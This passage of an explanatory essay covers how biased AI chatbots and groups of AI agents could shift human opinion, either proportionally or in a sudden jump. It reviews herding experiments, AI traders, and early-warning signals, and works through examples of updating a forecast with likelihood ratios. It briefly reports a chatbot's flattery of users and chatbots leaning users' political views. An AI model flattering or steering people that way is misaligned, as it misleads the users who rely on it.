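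People may also slow a shift, but their effect may not be proportional to their share of the group. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 spent 40 rounds describing an abstract shape in randomly drawn pairs, and each pair saw a score for how similar their descriptions were. The similarity of the final descriptions was 0.70 in an all-human group, 0.75 when an eighth of the members were AI agents, 0.53 at a third, 0.59 at a half and 0.73 at three-quarters.

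When the group had few agents, people led the agreement and used words like "rabbit" and "sit". When three-quarters of the group were agents, it agreed on words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and people reported liking the result less. People were less willing to copy partners they took for AI when the proportion of agents was lower, but this reluctance disappeared at three-quarters. Distrust may therefore limit AI influence only until AI agents become the majority, which is when limiting it would matter most. The evidence for this is thin, because there appears to have been only one group for each mix. Chen and colleagues also used a single family of models, and the effect was weaker with a smaller model. When a third of the group were AI agents, switching to the smaller model raised the similarity from 0.53 back to 0.73.

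*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) describes a different obstacle. Pairs of people developed shared descriptions as they worked together, and so did pairs of AI systems, but mixed pairs consistently failed to. Prompting the AI to write more like a person did not solve the problem. Perhaps the people in Chen and colleagues' groups adapted because they met many agents that used similar words. If so, a convention could spread quickly among AI agents but reach people only once many of the agents they met used it.

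### AI traders in financial markets

In financial markets, traders can profit from matching others even when no experimenter adds a reward for it. A trader who expects others to buy can profit by buying first, and one who expects others to sell will want to sell before they do.

Suppose a share pays $3 a year and investors could earn 5% elsewhere. They will pay (expected price next year + $3)/1.05 for it today. If everyone expects the price to stay the same, it settles at $60. If AI traders set the price and all forecast a $1 rise over the next year, it settles at $80, and if they all forecast a $2 rise, it settles at $100. Each extra dollar in the shared forecast adds $20 to the price, so the effect of the bias is amplified but still proportional.

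Now suppose that one trader in ten ignores the others and always forecasts $60, and that the price depends on the average forecast. The same $1 of optimism among the rest raises the price only to $66. If half the traders always forecast $60, it rises only to $60.91. The effect of a shared bias depends heavily on whether some traders keep forecasting what the share is worth.

Experiments suggest that the outcome varies by model. *Machine Spirits* (2026) recreated a well-known laboratory market with six AI traders and fifty periods, and found that different language models behaved very differently. It also cites a 2025 finding by Chen and others that newer reasoning models value assets at their fundamental worth. Such traders should herd less than people do. Because the results differ by model, a regulator would need to know which models firms use. If most firms chose the same one, its behavior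 would matter more than the average across models.

AI traders may also act more fully on their beliefs than human investors do. Among humans, the link between expectations and holdings is weak, often because of inertia or inattention. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), which simulated a market of only AI traders, found a stronger link. This would raise the gain, since more of each change in expectations would reach the price. The paper suggests that regulators could require stabilising instructions in the traders' prompts, which would be a form of damping.

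Simultaneous selling is the more likely cause of a jump. Suppose that selling 1% of a company's shares lowers the price by 1%, and that each 1% fall leads AI traders to sell another 0.5% of the shares. Each fall then causes another half as large (a gain of 0.5), and the selling dies out after doubling the initial fall. If a shared rule for limiting losses makes them sell 1% instead, each fall causes another of the same size (a gain of 1), and the selling continues until buyers with different rules step in.

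### An untested theory of discrimination

Caticha and colleagues' October 2026 theory applies similar ideas to trust. They simulated 100 learning agents, each with opinions on several issues and an estimate of how far to trust every other agent. Agreement builds trust, and each agent shifts its opinions towards those of agents it trusts and away from those of agents it distrusts. These rules alone split the population into two hostile camps.

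They then gave every agent a meaningless label, A or B, and made some agents slightly more likely to perceive agreement from their own group. When this bias is weak or rare, the camps that form are unrelated to the labels. When it is stronger and common enough, trust follows the labels, and sometimes opinions do too. If agents favour the other group instead, no stable camps form. The population shifts fairly abruptly between these four states, so near a boundary a slightly stronger or more widespread bias could have a large effect.

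The theory has some support from tests on a language model, which changed its opinion in the predicted direction in 95% of 550 trials and its trust in 86% of 712. These trials tested how one model responds to a message, while the four states come only from simulations of much simpler agents. Caticha and colleagues speculate that "human" and "AI" could become the two labels, because language models acting as judges tend to prefer their own writing. They propose testing groups of language agents and mixed groups of people and AI next, and the theory remains untested in deployed populations. If the theory is right, auditing one agent could reveal how strong its bias is, but a forecaster would also need to know how many other agents share it.

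## Which observations should change a forecast, and by how much?

In the minimum-wage example, a chatbot's lean raises support by 1 point among the 40% of adults who use it. That is 0.4 points across the population, or 0.8 with a multiplier of 2. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the lean sets off a jump of another 30 points. This adds 0.6 points, bringing the expected effect to 1.4. These inputs are all illustrative, but more than two-fifths of the expected effect depends on the 2% chance, the input a forecaster knows least about.

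### Updating with a likelihood ratio

How far a piece of evidence should move the 2% depends on its likelihood ratio. This is the chance of seeing the evidence if the population is near a jump, divided by the chance of seeing it otherwise. "Near" here means close enough for this particular lean to set off the jump. The rule is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

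A probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.020. Evidence that is three times as likely near a jump as elsewhere triples the odds to 0.061, a probability of about 6%. The expected effect rises from 1.4 points to about 2.5.

The probability of an observation under one hypothesis is not enough to tell a forecaster how likely that hypothesis is. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) recount a California case in which an expert witness put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description below 1 in 12 million. The lower courts convicted the defendant, and the state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. Suppose that six million people could have committed the crime. The odds that any one of them is guilty start at 1 to 6 million, and a match with a likelihood ratio of 12 million raises them to 2 to 1. The defendant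 then has a one in three chance of being innocent, rather than 1 in 12 million.

A forecaster makes a similar mistake by relying on a sign that often precedes jumps without checking how often it appears when no jump follows. Nobody has measured the ratio of these two frequencies for AI bias, so the ratios used here are judgements.

### Effects that grow faster than exposure

Doubling people's exposure to the bias doubles its effect if the effect is proportional, but more than doubles it near a jump. For example, under the hypothetical rule in the first section, where the gain rises with the shift, doubling the direct effect from 0.4 to 0.8 points multiplies the total effect by 2.45.

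Suppose a company compares regions with different levels of use and finds exactly that factor. If the standard error is 0.5, the result is only 1.5 times as likely under the invented rule as under a proportional one. If the standard error is 0.2, it is about 13 times as likely. How much the finding should change a forecast therefore depends on how precisely the company measured it.

An effect can also accelerate for ordinary reasons. A proportional effect speeds up if use of the chatbot is growing quickly, so a forecaster should plot the effect against exposure rather than the date. Later users may also be easier to persuade than early ones, or a new version of the model may be more biased. The weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues were too imprecise to show whether the effect was proportional or nonlinear, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

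### Change among people who do not use the AI

Social influence spreads part of the effect to people who never use the chatbot. The table shows the change in support, in points, assuming people influence users and non-users equally.

| Multiplier | Users | Non-users | Gap | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The gap between users and non-users is 1 point in every row, so an experiment that compares users with non-users from the same community measures the direct effect but not the multiplier. To measure the multiplier, researchers need to compare non-users in exposed communities with non-users elsewhere, for example by giving whole towns different versions of a chatbot.

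A steady shift among non-users is evidence for a multiplier, which is compatible with a proportional effect. Near a jump, the non-users' shift would keep growing at constant exposure until it was nearly as large as the users' shift. A recession or a news story could also move both groups, and non-users may still read posts edited by a chatbot.

The main obstacle is that the effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point change, a survey would need about 245,000 non-users in the exposed communities and as many in the comparison group. It would need more if the communities differed in other ways.

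### Similar communities that end up far apart

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers split the rest at random among eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

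Songs' market shares varied more between the worlds where people saw download counts than between random halves of the group that saw none. The differences grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

If the process is proportional, similar communities should respond similarly to the same push, apart from chance. If it is near a jump, they should split into two distinct groups, one that has hardly moved and one that has moved a long way. The music experiment produced a wide range of outcomes for songs of similar quality, which is evidence of strong social influence but not of a threshold. Hidden differences between communities could also split them into two groups, so random assignment is very valuable.

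In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used the same design to study political opinions. In one of their two experiments, 2,271 Democrats and Republicans gave their views on 20 unfamiliar issues. In eight of the ten worlds, participants could see which party had agreed more with each statement so far. On 13 of the issues, Democrats were more supportive than Republicans in at least one world and less supportive in at least one other. The party gap among the first ten participants predicted the later gap much better (a correlation of 0.67) than did the views of people who saw no party information (0.18).

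The researchers had chosen issues on which people had few existing opinions. The minimum wage is an old issue with established party positions, so its outcome should depend much less on who speaks first. But on a new issue, a chatbot used by many of the first people to take a position could tip every community the same way. The communities would then look alike even though each could have gone either way, as happened in the largest simulated groups of AI agents playing the naming game. So although divergence between communities is evidence of strong influence, similar outcomes are not good evidence against it.

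This test is much easier to run on AI agents. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the music experiment with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. The agents chose songs by title and read their lyrics. When they saw one another's recommendation counts in a random order, the worlds differed from one another more than the human worlds had, for all 13 models. When the songs appeared in order of popularity, the worlds differed slightly less than the human ones for three of the five reasoning models. The AI groups were also worse than people at recovering from a misleading start. More capable models followed the crowd less, so tests on older models may overstate the risk from newer ones.

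Small committees of agents can diverge too. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026), five agents discussed policy cases for 20 rounds. In a setup where exact reruns gave identical results, rewording a case without changing its meaning often changed the final recommendation. A separate test on commercial systems ran one case repeatedly with the same wording. The distance between runs grew by about 2% a round in committees with a single model and no assigned roles, and by about 10% in committees that mixed models. Over 17 rounds, those rates multiply the initial distance by about 1.5 and 5.

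A gain above 1 would produce a distance that grows every round. But a committee closely divided between two options could also change its decision after a trivial rewording. Reruns also do not always diverge. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) found that some of the same pairs of agents formed across repeated runs of one simulated world more often than chance would explain.

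Results from AI groups should change forecasts about AI groups much more than forecasts about people. *Bias Cascade* (2026) shows that agents could match people's individual choices at every point in time and still influence one another differently than people do.

### Effects that outlast their cause

After the developer removes the lean, a proportional effect fades, but most of a jump remains. A proportional effect fades more slowly when the gain is higher. After ten rounds of influence, 0.1% of the shift remains if the gain is 0.5, and 35% if it is 0.9. To tell the two apart, a forecaster therefore has to keep measuring until a proportional effect would have faded even with a high but stable gain.

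Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity lasts by reversing the popularity ranking on a similar music site, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. Among 12,207 participants, the false popularity of most songs became real over time. But Hashemi and colleagues note that the most appealing songs eventually recovered, so at least part of the effect faded, though slowly.

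An effect can also persist for reasons unrelated to a jump. One example is the accounts that X users kept following in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. A law passed while support was high might also remain in force after support fell.

A stronger test is to apply an equal push in the opposite direction. Under a proportional process, support should fall below where it started, whereas after a jump it may hardly move. Developers have good reasons not to bias a chatbot deliberately for this test. The result would also come too late to forecast that jump, though it could help with forecasts on similar issues.

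### Slower recovery and false alarms

In principle, a jump in a population comes with some warning, because each disturbance takes longer to die away as the gain approaches 1. Researchers call this critical slowing down. The table shows it for the population of similar people in the earlier threshold example, where a push of 0.048 sets off a jump.

| Push | Gain | Rounds for a small disturbance to halve |
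|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.61 | 1.4 |
| 0.04 | 0.79 | 2.9 |
| 0.047 | 0.91 | 8 |

If small random events disturb opinion in every round, slower recovery makes each reading more like the one before (higher autocorrelation) and opinion swing more widely (higher variance). Under a proportional process with a stable gain, neither autocorrelation nor variance should change.

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reports that both signs can also appear before a smooth change. A gain that rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and stays there raises the multiplier from 2 to 10 without any jump. A forecaster who sees recovery slow down should therefore increase both the multiplier and the chance of a jump. Variance can also rise because events have become more disruptive.

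Most of the slowing in the table comes just before the jump. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) found that the slowing can come even later in systems that combine fast and slow changes, because the fast changes hide it. Random shocks can also push a population over a threshold without warning.

The slowing would be hard to detect with opinion surveys, even if it came early. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a gain of 0.5 from one of 0.7, a forecaster needs about 250 readings at each level. If a round of influence takes a month, that is around 20 years of monthly surveys before the change and another 20 after it. *No warning for slow transitions* points out that the record has to be long compared with the time the system takes to respond. Sampling error would obscure the slowing even more, because it lowers the measured autocorrelation. If true opinion typically strays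 1 percentage point from its average, an autocorrelation of 0.9 would look like 0.26 in surveys of 1,000 people.

Beekeepers have a similar problem with failing colonies, despite having far better data. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, studied ten hives, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. Sensors recorded the temperature every 20 minutes. The researchers scored how well each warning sign distinguished collapsing hives from healthy ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 is no better than chance. The standard signs, variance and autocorrelation, scored 0.53 and 0.38. A fall in average temperature did best, at 0.66, but an alarm based on it went off in all ten hives, so its likelihood ratio was 1. Ten hives is a small sample, but the standard signs also did poorly in the researchers'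 simulations, where they needed about four years of data to become reliable.

The published record looks much better than this. Dakos and colleagues reviewed 229 papers that applied warning signs to real data, and 68% reported success. None of the social science papers reported a clear failure. The reviewers are cautious about these figures, partly because journals favour positive results and partly because most researchers already knew a shift had occurred when they looked for the signs.

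Boettiger and Hastings showed why looking for warning signs only in systems that shifted produces false alarms. They simulated animal populations that would die out if they fell below a critical size, and kept conditions constant so none was drifting towards that threshold. A few still collapsed by chance. In 266 such cases, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise beforehand, as they should before a true tipping point. The populations as a whole did not show this tendency. A stable population can fall below the critical size only through a rapid run of losses, and such a run looks like slower recovery.

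*Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?* (Burthe, Henrys and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by using 126 long records of plankton, fish and birds, whether or not they contained an abrupt shift. The study looked for "turning points", which included smooth changes in trend. Only about 15% of the rises in variance came before a turning point, and about 80% of the turning points had no such rise before them. These figures still don't give a likelihood ratio, because the study did not count the periods with neither a rise in variance nor a turning point.

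*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) cautions that an early-warning alarm tuned to famous past shifts may fit history well and still fail on future cases. For AI bias, a forecaster could instead choose a hundred issues now, record the warning signs for all of them, and wait to see which ones shift.

### Changes in the conditions themselves

A forecaster can also monitor the conditions that could cause a jump. Under a proportional process, people's thresholds stay varied, corrections keep pace with new biases, and rewards for matching others stay weak. At least one of these conditions should start to change as a population approaches a jump.

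Developers can measure AI agents' thresholds directly by telling each agent that 10%, 20% or 30% of the others have chosen an option and recording the percentage at which it switches. If agents from different companies increasingly switch at the same percentage, their thresholds are becoming more similar. Researchers studying people have to ask them how many others would need to back a policy publicly before they would too, and people may not act as they say they would.

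Correction times are easier to collect. A company could record when a lean first appeared in its chatbot's answers, when someone noticed it, and when the company fixed it. GPT-4o's flattery took days to correct. If mild political leans that used to last three months start lasting a year, damping has weakened. An apparent change could also come from better testing, which finds old leans that nobody had recorded.

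New rewards for matching would include a marketplace that pays AI agents for reaching agreement, or a social network that promotes posts its AI agrees with. The design of agents' memories matters too. In all four cases Shimao and colleagues tested, committees diverged less when each agent saw the last three arguments instead of the last fifteen.

These changes do not always make a jump more likely. Suppose the 2% comes from a 20% chance that a threshold exists and a 10% chance that the lean reaches it. If people's thresholds grow more alike, the chance that a threshold exists might rise to 50%, and the chance of a jump would then be 5%. But fewer people would have thresholds low enough to start the change. If that halves the chance of reaching the threshold, the chance of a jump is only 2.5%.

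### Which observations are worth the most?

The table ranks the six observations by how much seeing each one should change a forecast. The percentages are illustrative guesses about how often a competent search would find each one.

| Observation | Found near a jump | Found otherwise | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found | Ease of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar communities split into two groups | 25% | 5% | 5 | 0.79 | Easy for AI agents, hard for people |
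| Conditions have moved towards a jump | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.50 | Fairly easy with companies' records |
| Effect grows faster than exposure | 45% | 15% | 3 | 0.65 | Moderate; needs usage data |
| Effect outlasts its cause | 50% | 25% | 2 | 0.67 | Moderate, but comes late |
| Non-users catch up with users | 40% | 20% | 2 | 0.75 | Hard; needs very large surveys |
| Recovery becomes slower | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.88 | Hard for people, easier for AI agents |

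Conditions are the best place to start, even though they rank second, because companies already have much of the information and it can be available before any opinion has changed. For a system made up of AI agents, rerunning the same group many times should also come early, because it takes few resources.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster who sees two signs can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the signs are independent, both among populations near a jump and among other populations. Suppose each sign appears in 60% of populations near a jump and 20% of others, a ratio of 3. If the signs are independent within each group, both appear in 36% of populations near a jump and 4% of others, a ratio of 9. Seeing both then raises the chance of a jump from 2% to 16%, and the expected effect to 5.5 points.

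Now suppose both signs come from the same surveys. If the first appears, the second also appears 90% of the time near a jump and 80% of the time elsewhere. Both therefore appear in 54% of cases near a jump and 16% of cases elsewhere, a ratio of only 3.4. The chance of a jump is then 6% and the expected effect is 2.7 points, about half the effect found by multiplying the signs' separate ratios. With three such signs, multiplying would give a 36% chance and an expected effect of 11.5 points, although the third sign might add almost no information.

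Two signs from the same data can disagree. Burthe and colleagues found that variance and autocorrelation led to different classifications in 43% of their records. So a forecaster needs to estimate, preferably before looking at either sign, how much the second should change the forecast once the first has appeared.

### Evidence against a jump

The best evidence against a jump is that the population responded proportionally to an earlier, larger push in the same direction under similar conditions. If such a response is a tenth as likely when a population is near a jump as when it isn't, observing it lowers the chance of a jump from 2% to 0.2% and the expected effect from 1.4 points to about 0.9. The chance should also fall if the response follows a straight line across regions with very different levels of exposure, if views quickly return to what they were after a developer removes a lean,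 if mild leans are being corrected faster, or if thresholds are growing more varied.

Failing to find a threshold is much weaker evidence. In the table, finding no slowing in recovery has a ratio of 0.88, which lowers a 2% chance to 1.8%. A search can miss a threshold because the slowing has not appeared yet, the record is too short, or noise hides the threshold, as it did in the ecologists' simulations. If a search had little chance of finding a threshold, its failure to find one should barely change the forecast.

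Overlap among the signs also causes overconfidence when they are not found. Multiplying all six "not found" ratios gives 0.11, which would leave a 0.2% chance of a jump. But the same short record or noisy survey could have hidden several signs at once, so the chance should fall by less.

### Stating the forecast

The next table changes one illustrative input at a time. The first row is the running example.

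| Change to the example | Chance of a jump before evidence | Chance after | Expected effect before (points) | Expected effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 6% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Lower starting chance | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Higher starting chance | 10% | 25% | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Likelihood ratio of 1.5 | 2% | 3% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Likelihood ratio of 10 | 2% | 17% | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| Jump of 10 points | 2% | 6% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
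| Multiplier of 5 | 2% | 6% | 2.6 | 3.7 |

The starting chance matters most across these ranges. The same evidence raises the chance of a jump by less than 0.1 percentage points when a jump is very unlikely to begin with, and by 4.5 points when the starting chance is 10%.

When a threshold is hidden, the average poorly describes what will happen. In the running example, the updated forecast is a 94% chance of a 0.8-point shift and a 6% chance of a shift of about 31 points.

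A forecaster should therefore report the whole distribution, including uncertainty about the gain. With the earlier spread (a mean gain of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2), the median forecast is about 0.8 points both before and after the evidence, but the 95th percentile rises from about 3 points to about 31 because the chance of a jump has risen above 5%. The evidence changes almost nothing for someone planning for the most likely outcome, but someone deciding whether to pay for protection against a jump should now be willing to pay nearly three times as much.
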